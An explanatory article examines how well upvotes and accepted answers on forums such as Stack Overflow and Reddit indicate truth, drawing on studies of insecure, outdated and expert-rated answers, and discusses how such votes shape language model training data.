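# Forum votes as a signal of truth in language model training data

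## How forum votes work and how forum answers reach language models

On community question answering (CQA) sites, people post questions, others answer them, and readers rate the answers. Well-known examples are Yahoo! Answers, Quora and Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that opened in 2008. Many boards on the discussion site Reddit work similarly. Because of the ratings, later readers don't have to judge every answer themselves.

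Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have found a second use for forum votes. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and its builders need a way to tell good text from bad. Forum votes are attractive because millions of people have already cast them, for free, on answers to real questions. But a vote mostly means that somebody liked an answer or found it useful, and how well votes indicate that an answer is true depends partly on the voting rules.

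### From question to accepted answer

*A Survey of Community Question Answering* (Patra, 2017) describes how a thread proceeds on most community question-answering sites. Moderators check a new question for inappropriate content and sometimes for duplication. Other users post answers and vote on one another's. The answer that the asker picks, or the one with the most upvotes, then becomes the "best" answer.

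*The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that grew out of Stack Overflow and covers subjects from mathematics to cooking. In its data, which run to September 2014, the first answer to a question came after a median of 2.77 hours, and the answer that the asker eventually accepted came after a median of 4.47 hours. Questions drew almost three answers on average, but 42% got only one and about 10% got none. Readers therefore had no choice between answers in roughly half of all threads, and a lone answer appears at the top of the page however poor it is.

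Readers can vote each answer up or down. An answer's score, which Reddit calls karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stack Exchange lists the answers with the highest scores first, with ties in random order. Stack Overflow's *Why is voting important?*, a guide to the company's workplace product, advises users to upvote posts that "show research effort and are useful and clear". Elsewhere in its help pages, Stack Overflow says that voting also makes incorrect content fall to the bottom. That would happen only if voters noticed the errors, and a post can show effort, be useful and be clear while getting a fact wrong.

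Downvoting an answer also requires more than upvoting one. Stack Overflow users historically needed 15 points of reputation, the site's measure of standing, to upvote an answer and 125 to downvote one. Stack Overflow (2025) has since introduced "free votes", which let newcomers take part before they reach those levels. A user who downvotes an answer also loses a point. In *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), Stack Overflow contrasted this with Reddit, which has no such penalty, and guessed that downvotes were much rarer on its own site as a result. At the time, it also capped each user at 30 votes a day. Readers may therefore spot a mistake in an answer without downvoting it.

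Acceptance is a separate mark that only the asker can give. According to the official FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the site where users discuss the network itself, the asker must wait 15 minutes after posting, can accept only one answer at a time, and can switch to another at any time. It advises choosing the answer that was most helpful "to you, personally". Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* cautions that acceptance is not a final verdict, that some askers never return to accept an answer, and that those who do may leave the checkmark where it is when a better answer arrives. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers accepted an answer to 59% of questions on both technical and non-technical sites. A missing checkmark is therefore weak evidence against an answer.

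Stack Exchange users disagree about how much the asker's opinion is worth. Until September 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the answer the asker had accepted to the top, above answers with higher scores. It dropped the pin after almost yearly requests since 2013, and staff asked on Meta Stack Exchange whether other sites wanted the same change. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu dropped the pin, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. One user in that discussion argued that the asker is the person least qualified to judge which answer is best. Another replied that the asker at least has a reason to try the solution, whereas bystanders upvote whatever looks convincing. That user reported seeing answers that had many upvotes but did not work, including some that had been accepted. A moderator of Skeptics, a site for examining doubtful claims, wrote that accepting an answer made little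 sense there and that the pin did harm.

Voters and askers sometimes prefer different answers. Stack Overflow awards a Populist badge to the author of a thread's highest-scoring answer if it has more than twice the score of an accepted answer with more than 10 points. In February 2026, 21 users earned the badge (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company says such answers sometimes show another approach and sometimes replace an outdated solution. Even when votes and acceptance agree, they are not independent. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before.

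Authors earn reputation from both votes and acceptances. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* describes reputation as a rough measure of how much the community trusts a person. An author gains 10 points for an upvote on an answer and 15 for an acceptance, and loses 2 for a downvote. A user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes, but acceptances don't count toward this cap. These weights matter to anyone using reputation as a sign of expertise, because an answer with ten upvotes and ten downvotes has a score of zero but earns its author 80 points. Someone who writes many contested answers can therefore build up a high reputation.

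### Relevance, helpfulness, credibility and veracity

People who call an answer "good" may mean at least four different things: that it is relevant (it addresses the question), helpful (the asker can use it), credible (a reader finds it believable), or true (it holds up when someone checks it against an outside source). Researchers in this field call the last of these veracity.

A thread from Qatar Living, a web forum about life in Qatar, shows that a reply can be rated good and still be false. A user asked how long a wife could stay in the country on a visit visa with monthly extensions, having heard that the limit was six months. One reply gave the maximum as nine months and another as six. A third user complained that the forum had dealt with this many times, told the asker to search, and added that the answer was six months. *Fact Checking in Community Forums* (Mihaylova, Nakov and colleagues,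 2018) takes the example from a dataset whose labels came from an earlier research contest. Under that contest's rules, all three replies count as good because they address the question. A government website confirmed that the limit was six months, so the first reply was false.

Relevance cannot distinguish the three replies, and credibility helps little. Both the nine-month reply and the correct one beneath it are short and flat. A reader could notice that "six months" recurs in this thread and others, which Mihaylova and colleagues accept as a useful clue. They still required support from a credible outside source before labelling an answer true, because a forum can agree on an error. Helpfulness is also a poor test here, because the false reply would have seemed helpful to the asker until the visa ran out.

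A programmer who tries a suggested fix often learns within a minute whether the error message has gone away, so the checkmark on an accepted answer can reflect a real test, though not of whether the code is secure or will still work in two years. Someone who asks about visas, medicine or history has no such test at hand and accepts whatever seems right at the time. Highly upvoted replies may not even be relevant. Patra notes that the most upvoted reply is sometimes a meme or a sarcastic one-liner that does not answer the question.

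*Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources* (2017) argues that research often confuses credibility with factuality. *SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019), which describes an automatic fact-checking contest built on the same forum, defines credibility as a subjective perception of a statement, as opposed to whether the statement is true. A study in which volunteers rate answers for "quality" may therefore have measured how believable the answers were. In that case, a match between the ratings and the votes would not be evidence that voters had picked out the true answers.

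A statement can also become true or false after people have voted on it. Mihaylova and colleagues point out that "There is an IKEA in Doha" was false until the shop opened and true afterwards. Answers about visa rules and software libraries can change in the same way, but their upvotes remain. The problem is growing on Stack Overflow because so little new material arrives that most of the archive, and most of the votes on it, are now years old. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 new questions in September 2026, against 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

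Some forum answers are true only under conditions that the author leaves out. A Qatar Living user asked whether he could bring his wife in on a family visa when she lacked a document from her employer. The reply, "Yes you can", is true only in some cases. Other answers are neither true nor false. In February 2026 Stack Overflow opened opinion-based questions to all its users, and votes on answers to those questions can only express preference.

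### When a vote is evidence of truth

Votes are a signal of truth if approved answers are correct more often than answers in general. Testing this means comparing the share of correct answers among approved answers with the share among all answers. In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 answers, all checked against outside sources, an answer could count as approved if its score is at least 3, for example.

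| | Correct | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not approved | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of all the answers, 60% are correct. Of the approved ones, 75% are. The votes therefore carry some information, and the likelihood ratio measures how much:

likelihood ratio = (share of correct answers that voters approved) ÷ (share of wrong answers that voters approved)

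Here voters approved half of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, meaning a correct answer is twice as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Without the votes, the odds that an answer is correct are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 2 gives the odds for an approved answer, 3 to 1, which is the 75% in the table. A ratio of 1 would mean that the votes carry no information about correctness, and a ratio below 1 would mean that voters favour wrong answers.

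Without the likelihood ratio, the share of correct answers among approved ones can mislead, because it also depends on how many of the forum's answers are correct overall. On a forum where 90% of all answers are correct, 90% of approved answers will be correct even if voters approve at random. If only 10% of answers are correct, more than two thirds of the approved ones will be wrong even with a likelihood ratio of 4. Researchers who check only accepted answers can therefore report an error rate, but they must also check a sample of answers that nobody accepted to tell whether acceptance helped.

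The likelihood ratio also depends on whether answers are compared within threads or across them. Suppose that easy questions have drawn 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and hard questions another 100, 30 of them correct. Many people read the easy threads, and voters approve 80% of the answers there but only 20% in the hard threads, in both cases approving right and wrong answers at the same rate. The likelihood ratio within each group is therefore 1. When the groups are pooled, however, voters have approved 78 of the 120 correct answers and 22 of the 80 wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.4. Scores would help someone decide which pages to keep, because high scores lead to the easy, mostly correct threads, but they would not help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

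*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of what human preference data contain, controls for a question's topic, difficulty and age in one of its three tests on Stack Overflow. That test uses bounties, which are reputation points that users can offer for a winning answer to a question. It compares each of 7,103 bounty winners only with other answers to the same question. The other two tests use acceptance and votes. The study treats acceptance, bounties and votes as different kinds of judgement, made by the asker, the bounty-giver and the crowd respectively.

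### Three routes from forum to model

Forum answers first enter language models as plain text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of documents that includes forum threads. Stack Overflow stated in an October 2026 blog post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that its "human-validated content" helps to train and improve models. Votes need not matter at this stage. Unless the developer sorts answers by score, a wrong answer that readers voted down is included alongside the right one.

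Developers can also use popular forum answers to select other training text. They train a quality filter, typically a small classifier, to recognise writing that resembles those answers, then run it over billions of web pages to decide which ones enter the training set. Most of those pages were never voted on, but forum voters' preferences, including any preference for confident but mistaken answers, still affect the model's training data on every subject.

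Votes can also serve as preference labels. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer, which requires many pairs of texts with the better one marked. Forums can supply these in bulk. Stack Overflow periodically publishes its archive under a Creative Commons licence. According to *A Hybrid LTR-based System via Social Context Embedding for Recommending Solutions* (2026), the archive is about 70 gigabytes when compressed and includes files for posts and votes, as well as the identifier of each question's accepted answer. A developer can then pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one from the same thread. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* draws its vote test from a pool of 137,994 ranked pairs of this kind, and warns that earlier answers gather votes and acceptance mechanically. In some of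 those pairs, the answer marked as better may just be the one posted first.

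## Programming answers checked for security, correct use of libraries and age

Programming answers are convenient for testing whether votes indicate truth, because researchers can compare the code with written rules, or with how other programmers do the same job, without asking anyone whether it looks right. They have checked answers for security holes, misuse of software libraries and outdated advice. Accepted and upvoted answers were about as likely as other answers to contain security holes or misuse libraries. Many of the faulty answers still did what the asker wanted, so such faults do not always make an answer false.

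### Java security answers

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined Stack Overflow answers with Java code for tasks such as encrypting data or connecting safely to a server. From more than 40 million posts, they kept answers whose questions had relevant tags and whose code called a security library. This left 25,855 code snippets in 23,224 answers. That was too many to read, so they ran a program that finds duplicated code and read only the 8,690 snippets, in 2,657 groups, that appeared at least twice in similar form.

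The researchers labelled each snippet by hand, using a list of insecure practices from earlier work. The list includes ciphers with known weaknesses, encryption keys written directly into the program, RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and connections that accept any server's certificate. They labelled a snippet secure if it used a security library and had none of the faults on the list, and they counted an answer as insecure if it contained any insecure snippet. Almost two thirds of the groups were unrelated to security. The rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones, so 45% of the 1,429 relevant answers were insecure.

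Askers had accepted 536 of those 1,429 answers:

| | Secure | Insecure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 297 | 239 | 536 |
| Not accepted | 488 | 405 | 893 |
| All | 785 | 644 | 1,429 |

Askers accepted 37.8% of the secure answers and 37.1% of the insecure ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so acceptance gives almost no information about whether an answer is secure. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true ratio could be between about 0.89 and 1.17, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the answers are copies of one another. A developer who kept only the accepted answers would discard more than 60% of the material and raise the share of secure answers only from 54.9% to 55.4%.

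The writer's reputation was a slightly better guide to security than Chen and colleagues suggest. They stress that 71 of 208 answers by "trusted users", people with at least 20,000 reputation points, were insecure. That is 34%, as their abstract says (their introduction gives 26 of 72, or 36%), but the rate for all answers was 45%. Trusted users wrote 137 of the 785 secure answers and 71 of the 644 insecure ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This could reflect expertise, or a few prolific people who happened to copy secure code. Among all users, those who wrote secure answers had a higher average reputation than those who wrote insecure ones, 18,654 points against 14,678, but the researchers classed the overall difference as negligible.

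### Why the insecure answers had higher scores

Insecure answers had an average score of 14, and secure ones an average of 5. But when Chen and colleagues compared the two groups by rank instead of by average, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a typical insecure answer did not outscore a typical secure one. A small number of very popular insecure answers must have pulled up the average. Someone who selects only answers with very high scores may therefore still get a disproportionate share of insecure ones.

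Traffic explains part of the difference in votes. Threads with insecure answers had about 36,500 views on average, against 18,700 for threads with secure ones. Twice as many readers could produce about twice as many votes, and adjusting for this would reduce the ratio of votes from almost 3 to roughly 1.4. Among answers about hashing (turning data into a short fingerprint), the insecure ones had 2.8 times the average score but 3.5 times the views, so they got fewer votes per view. Views are an imperfect control, because all answers in a thread share one view count and a popular answer may attract visitors. The averages also exaggerate the difference in views, since a randomly chosen insecure answer would be in a busier thread than a randomly chosen secure one only about 55% of the time.

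Age probably explains less. Older answers have had more time to collect votes, but a randomly chosen insecure answer would be older than a randomly chosen secure one only 53 or 54 times in 100. A few very old and very popular answers could still greatly affect the average.

The share of insecure answers also varied by subject. Of the 505 answers about SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt traffic between a program and a server, 355 (70%) were insecure, compared with a third of the answers in the other four categories combined. Insecure answers had the higher average score in every category, but the difference was statistically significant only for random number generation, which accounts for about 2% of the answers. With so few answers and so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

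None of these studies compares a secure answer with an insecure one to the same question, so they cannot establish whether readers who saw both would have voted for the insecure one. The data do show that a high score is no reason to believe a Java security answer is safe.

### When insecure code answers the question

A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program that cannot verify the certificate normally stops with an error. The most frequently copied insecure code in the sample removes the error by accepting every certificate. The program then works, but it would also connect to an impostor. This code appeared in 32 answers, 13 of which were accepted by the askers. Only one of the 32 answers warned against using the code in a finished product, and six others had a comment about the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning.

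The most frequently copied secure code appeared in 65 answers to people who could not get an Android app to log in to Facebook. Chen and colleagues judged that most of these answers were relevant but did not solve the problem. Askers accepted just 18 of them (28%), compared with 41% for the insecure code. This difference makes sense if askers were reporting whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

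In another case, someone asked how to use an insecure method, the ECB mode of the AES cipher, in Java. ECB is weak because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. A user with a reputation of about 27,700 supplied the code, and gave almost identical code to someone who had asked for a different mode, CFB. The researchers labelled the first answer insecure and the second secure, though both did what the asker had requested. The first answer's failing was that it did not mention ECB's weakness.

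Some answers also became insecure after people had voted on them. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5, a hashing method, and four used version 1.0 of the TLS protocol. The researchers say experts found these broken only in 2011 and 2012, so it is hard to blame earlier voters for approving them. But later discoveries don't explain all the insecure answers. The Flame malware exploited MD5's weakness in 2012, yet the number of answers suggesting MD5 peaked in 2014. In every year of the sample, at least 41% of the answers were insecure.

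An insecure answer can therefore still be correct. Code that accepts every certificate is a true answer to "how do I make this error go away?" but a bad one to "how do I connect safely?". Askers often write the first question when they need an answer to the second, and later readers copy the code without knowing what the asker needed it for. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that insecure snippets from Stack Overflow had reached 196,403 Android apps. Accepted answers have some value as training text because their code solved someone's immediate problem, but acceptance doesn't show that the code is safe.

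### How far duplicated code represents the site

The 1,429 answers are not a random sample of Java security answers. Selecting duplicated code favours advice that people repeat, and the selected answers had more views than those left out. They are therefore a reasonable guide to what readers come across, but the selection may exaggerate the share of insecure code, since groups of duplicated insecure snippets were somewhat larger on average than groups of secure ones (3.8 snippets against 3.0).

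Chen and colleagues found 109 users who had posted the same code more than once. In a sample of 103 such cases, 46 did not directly answer the question. The researchers suspect that some users were collecting reputation points. If so, the sample contains an unusual number of careless answers, and the checkmark might be more informative elsewhere.

*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer copies of the site's data, and four of them gave significantly different results. One of the six studies had searched Python answers for calls to functions with known risks, looking only at questions cited by projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of accepted answers containing at least one insecure snippet was 9.8% in data from 2018 and 2.2% in data from 2022. Both figures are far below the 45% in the Java sample, because that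 sample consists entirely of security code and most Python answers have nothing to do with security. For the same reason, the 45% is not an error rate for Stack Overflow as a whole.

Another of the six studies compared accepted answers with other answers about C, C++ and Android apps. It used a tool that looks for security-related changes between the first and latest versions of an answer, such as edits to security-sensitive functions. The original researchers classed 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others as insecure. On data from 2022, Jallow and Bugiel got 7.72% and 6.61%, so accepted answers were now slightly more likely than the others to be classed as insecure.

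The newer percentages are close to worthless as error rates. When Jallow and Bugiel checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand, only 11% were actually insecure, whereas the original researchers had reported 91%. The tool also can't examine an answer that nobody has edited. The comparison safely shows only that neither round found a large benefit from acceptance.

Reputation was also a weak signal of security. In the Python data, users with high and low reputations were about equally likely to post insecure code. In a separate check of C and C++ answers, reputation had an extremely small effect on the number of weaknesses. The likelihood ratio of 1.6 for trusted users in the Java sample may therefore be specific to that sample.

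The number of faults found in JavaScript answers depends heavily on which rules are checked, so the share of answers that break a rule is a very misleading guide to how many are wrong. The original study ran ESLint, a program that checks code against a list of rules, on accepted answers and found violations in every snippet. But about 80% of the 7.4 million violations that Jallow and Bugiel counted in newer data were matters of style, the most common being about semicolons. Only 8,762 were in the category of possible errors.

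### Misused programming interfaces

Programmers use a library through its application programming interface, or API. Using an API correctly often requires several steps in the right order, such as opening a file, writing to it and closing it. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an early draft of a study published in 2018, describes a way to check thousands of answers for missing steps without labelling each by hand.

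The researchers built a program that searched more than 7 million Java projects on GitHub for code calling a given function. The program discarded unrelated lines, looked for sequences of calls that many projects shared, and noted the conditions that programmers usually check first. A person removed the irrelevant patterns. The program then compared the remaining patterns with code on Stack Overflow and flagged code that departed from them.

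Two answers about writing to a file with Java's FileChannel had flaws, even though askers had accepted them and other users had upvoted them. The first never closes the file. This rarely matters in a short program, because the operating system closes the file when the program ends, but a program that runs for weeks can reach its limit on open files. The second closes the file but doesn't handle errors during writing, so it may crash when several parts of a program use the same file at once.

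More than half of the 31,801 posts in the draft contained a potential misuse. In the published version, which covered 217,818 posts, the share was 31%, the figure that Chen and colleagues quote. Given this difference, neither number should be treated as the error rate of Java answers.

In the draft, 51% of the posts that askers had accepted or readers had upvoted contained a potential misuse, against 50% of the rest. Whatever proportion of posts had such approval, these percentages imply that approval has a likelihood ratio between about 0.96 and 1 as evidence that a post contains no potential misuse. Among the approved posts, the researchers also saw no strong correlation in either direction between a post's score and violations. Voters might miss a weak cipher because security experts are rare, but they apparently did not penalise ordinary programming mistakes either, such as forgetting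 to close a file.

One reason for caution is that the standard of correctness is itself a kind of popularity, since it comes from what most programmers do, and most programmers can be sloppy. The researchers give the example of Java's PrintWriter, which programmers should close in a way that works even after an error. Only 17% of the GitHub code that closes it does so. Even for FileChannel, only 1,425 of the 3,277 pieces of GitHub code that wrote to one handled errors in the recommended way, and only 1,245 closed the channel afterwards. Human review helps with this problem but cannot remove it.

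The other reason is that a forum answer is usually an illustration. Someone who asks which function writes text to a file wants to see that function, and ten lines of error handling would make the answer harder to read. Such an answer is correct but incomplete. The omission becomes a fault when a reader, or a model that has learned from many such answers, copies the code into a program that needs the error handling.

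### Answers that have gone out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or in any of its answers, because the discussion might then be about obsolete software. This left 52,177 answers. They checked a sample of 669 by hand and found that three quarters were obsolete.

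In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer. Software seldom goes out of date in a day, so these answers were probably already obsolete when posted. In one case, a commenter pointed out the problem within two minutes and the author corrected it. Votes for an obsolete answer may therefore have been undeserved even when they were cast.

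Among all obsolete answers on the site, the share that were obsolete when posted may not be 58.4%, because the method finds early problems more easily than late ones. A new answer gets immediate attention from the asker and from people answering the same question, while one that goes out of date six years later may never get a comment. About a quarter of the flagged answers were false alarms.

The flagged answers are only about 0.2% of the 23 million on the site at the time, which is surely a severe undercount. Without relying on those keywords, the researchers also searched for answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Of 21,591 such answers, half cited an RFC that a newer one had since replaced, and authors or editors had updated only 611 of these. Citing a replaced standard isn't always a mistake, because the new one may keep the relevant rule. *Are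 Online Code Examples Reliable?* cites another check, where 86 of 200 accepted answers used deprecated APIs, which their makers advise against using. This was acknowledged somewhere on Stack Overflow for only three of the 86.

An obsolete answer may still be correct for some readers. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers in their sample still worked on older systems or remained usable even though a better method existed. One comment noted that an answer was obsolete from version 3.0.0 of the web framework Rails onwards, but anyone maintaining an older Rails site could still use it. Such answers are correct for a particular version, which their authors often do not name. A programmer can check the version before copying the code, but a language model may learn the answer as if it applied to every version.

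Accepted answers also go out of date, and they made up 44.1% of the answers flagged as obsolete. Readers probably try accepted answers more often and therefore find more of their problems, so the figure does not show that askers favour outdated code. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the share of accepted answers among those that were up to date. The researchers searched the records for askers who had moved the checkmark to another answer after someone reported that the accepted one was obsolete, and found none. Askers seem to leave the checkmark where they put it when they solved the problem.

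### Comments as corrections

Comments below an answer sometimes identify faults that its votes don't. Zhang and colleagues found that 78.6% of the comments reporting an obsolete answer gave some evidence, such as a version number, a link or an error message. In 44.8% of cases, a comment also supplied an updated solution. The largest group of people who reported obsolete answers (38.2%) had not taken part in the thread before. Many had presumably come from a search engine, tried the code and found that it failed. Their comments are based on a test of the code, as an asker's acceptance can be, but the test is more recent.

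These corrections seldom lead to a change in the answer itself. In the sample the researchers read by hand, 20.5% of obsolete answers were updated after the comment, and in 6.3% of cases somebody posted a new answer. These changes took about four months on average. One answerer who was asked to correct an obsolete answer lacked the time and told the commenter to do it.

Users also rarely fix insecure code. Jallow and Bugiel traced Java snippets from questions and answers that an earlier study had labelled, and found that users fixed only nine of the 687 insecure ones between 2016 and 2023. Across the whole site, they counted 3.1 million posts with a comment about security. For 98,139 of these, about 3%, someone had also made an edit described as a security change. The true share of corrected posts is probably higher, because most people who edit code on the site leave no description, and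 many of the comments may not have called for a change. Still, a reader or model that sees only the answer will usually miss a warning in the comments.

Readers of the full page may also miss a comment warning that an answer is out of date. Stack Overflow shows at most five comments under an answer and hides the rest behind a link. It ranks them by upvotes and breaks ties by age, with the oldest first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, studied 32.2 million comments and found that 87.7% had no upvotes, so the oldest comments usually stay visible while newer ones are hidden. Reports that an answer has gone out of date tend to come late, which makes them more likely to be hidden.

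Among answers with more than five comments, the site hid 42.5% of comments that mentioned "obsolete" or "outdate" and 38.9% of those that mentioned "vulnerable", compared with 40.5% of all comments. Warnings were thus about as likely to be hidden as comments in general, and upvotes on comments did almost nothing to bring warnings to the top.

Most answers have too few comments for any to be hidden. In the study of obsolete answers, 73.5% of the comments that reported the problem were the first ones readers saw. Hidden comments are concentrated under popular answers. Only 5.8% of all answers have any, but those answers account for 30.5% of views, and their median score is 3.7 times that of commented answers with nothing hidden. A quality filter that selects for high scores will therefore pick many answers with hidden comments. If the developer also leaves out the comments, the model is trained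 on the code that voters approved without the later report that it no longer works.

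## General and medical answers checked by experts

Researchers can't test an explanation of inflation or a reply about a rash by running it, as they can with code, so they ask experts to mark mistakes or choose the better of two answers. Experts found popular explanations on Reddit mostly accurate but incomplete. When they compared two answers to the same question, they preferred the more upvoted one somewhat more often than chance. The findings of medical forum audits range from reassuring to harsh, but the audits covered here did not test whether upvoted replies were more accurate than the rest.

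### Reddit's most popular explanations

r/ExplainLikeImFive, or ELI5, is a Reddit board where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Its top answers have influence beyond Reddit, because developers have used them as examples of good text when training quality filters. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, collected 698 questions with their highest-voted answers, mostly from late 2022 and early 2023. The questions covered physics, chemistry, biology, technology, economics, history and law. The researchers left out answers of fewer than 50 words, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, answer the same questions at a similar length.

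Three judges in each field, aged 22 to 32 and with a degree in the subject, read both answers. They marked every passage they considered faulty and gave a reason. A passage counted as a factual error if it conflicted with verifiable facts. The judges also marked irrelevant passages, missing information, unhelpful examples or links, and false assumptions in the question. An answer's factuality score was the share of its sentences without a factual error.

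The top-voted human answers scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness and on the usefulness of their examples and links. Only 13% of the marks for factual errors, in human and GPT-4 answers combined, covered more than one sentence.

One top-voted answer explained that countries struggle to build nuclear weapons because the fuel is hard to get, and called uranium a "fairly rare element". The judge marked the claim about rarity as false, citing the World Nuclear Association. The answer's main point, that a bomb needs a scarce form of uranium, doesn't depend on that claim. A reader would be mostly better informed after reading the answer, but a model trained on it would also be trained on the false sentence.

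In technology and economics, the judges found false assumptions in about 40% of the questions. An answer can accept such an assumption without stating anything false. But popular answers sometimes correct the asker. When one user asked how prisoners build so much muscle on terrible nutrition, the top-voted answer pointed out that prison food does contain calories and protein.

Because Sachdeva and colleagues examined only the highest-voted human answers, their results can't show how much the votes helped.

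The judges preferred GPT-4's answer to the top-voted human one 81% of the time. They chose the human answer most often in physics (33%) and least often in history (9%). The researchers think GPT-4's fluency and persuasiveness contributed to this preference, so the gap does not measure accuracy. The judges also disagreed with one another. On a subset of about 15% of the questions, the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.59 in law but 0.01 in physics.

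### How often experts prefer the more upvoted answer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) took questions posted in the second half of 2021 on ELI5 and r/AskHistorians, a Reddit board about history. For 65 of the questions, they showed experts a highly upvoted answer and one with fewer upvotes, and asked which was better. The 13 experts each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it.

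| Field | Experts | Pairs of answers | Judgements in favour of the more upvoted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Choosing the answer with more upvotes matches the experts' choice 62.4% of the time on average across the seven fields, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so differences between easy and hard threads can't explain the result. But with only 65 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 75%, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

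Upvotes matched the biologists and historians about as often as these experts agreed with one another. The biologists' agreement score was 0.52 and the historians' was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each option wins about half the time overall, two biologists chose the same answer in roughly 76% of cases and two historians in roughly 83%. The upvotes matched a biologist 77% of the time and a historian 80% of the time. In physics, two experts agreed in about 75% of cases, but the upvotes matched them only half the time.

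This comparison makes the upvotes look somewhat better than they should. The agreement scores also cover 75 questions where the experts compared a human answer with one written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues report that experts agreed more when both answers were human, so two biologists reading only human answers would probably have agreed more than 76% of the time.

An expert's preference for an answer also doesn't show that the answer is true. Xu and colleagues read 50 of the experts' explanations for their choices between human and GPT-3 answers. The experts mentioned accuracy in 36 of them, more than any other quality, but ease of understanding most often decided the choice. One question was why people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides. The human answer described a single theory and warned that the matter seemed unsettled. GPT-3 gave two causes, a hormonal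 one and the greater exposure of hair on top to the sun and other outside influences. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more, but noted that both answers had missed genetics, a major cause.

Experts are still better placed than most readers to notice errors. When non-experts explained similar choices in an earlier study, they mentioned accuracy in only 20 of 50 explanations, and more often cited conciseness or specific detail as the deciding factor. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) describes interviews with people, mostly computer science graduate students, who had compared ELI5 answers. Even with access to Wikipedia, they found it hard to tell whether answers on unfamiliar subjects were correct, and they said experts would do better. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers, whereas Xu's experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.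 Many ELI5 voters come to the board because they don't know the subject, and few are likely to spend even two minutes checking an answer.

### Health threads on Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) judged forum health advice favourably in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*. They chose 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient, looking for questions the asker could have taken to a doctor. Eight doctors and nine people without medical training rated the threads from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and whether the asker was likely to act appropriately. Each thread had at least two assessors.

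Assessors rated the information somewhat or very inaccurate (a score of 4 or 5) in 11 of the 79 assessments (14%). They complained more often of missing information, in 18 assessments (23%), and thought that the asker might do something dangerous in only three (4%). Doctors and non-doctors rated threads inaccurate at the same rate of 14%, in 8 of 58 and 3 of 21 assessments respectively.

The assessors rated whole threads, so a bad reply did less harm if someone else corrected it. A parent on Mumsnet asked whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox on purpose. Some users saw little harm, while others called it dangerous. After reading the replies, the parent concluded that the ideal age was between two and six. One doctor gave the thread the worst possible rating for accuracy, but another assessor commented that the parent had reached the right conclusion. A developer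 who extracts single replies may lose the correction, as with comments on Stack Overflow.

Of the three sites, Reddit had the largest share of top ratings, at 22%, compared with 12% for Patient and 6% for Mumsnet. It also received 7 of the 11 worst ratings in the study. Cole and colleagues suggest that forums with voting may be well suited to passing on good information, since users can counter a poor post with a better one. But the study included only nine Reddit threads and didn't compare the votes on individual replies with their accuracy, so it can't show that voting explains Reddit's larger share of top ratings.

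### Doctors' replies on r/AskDocs

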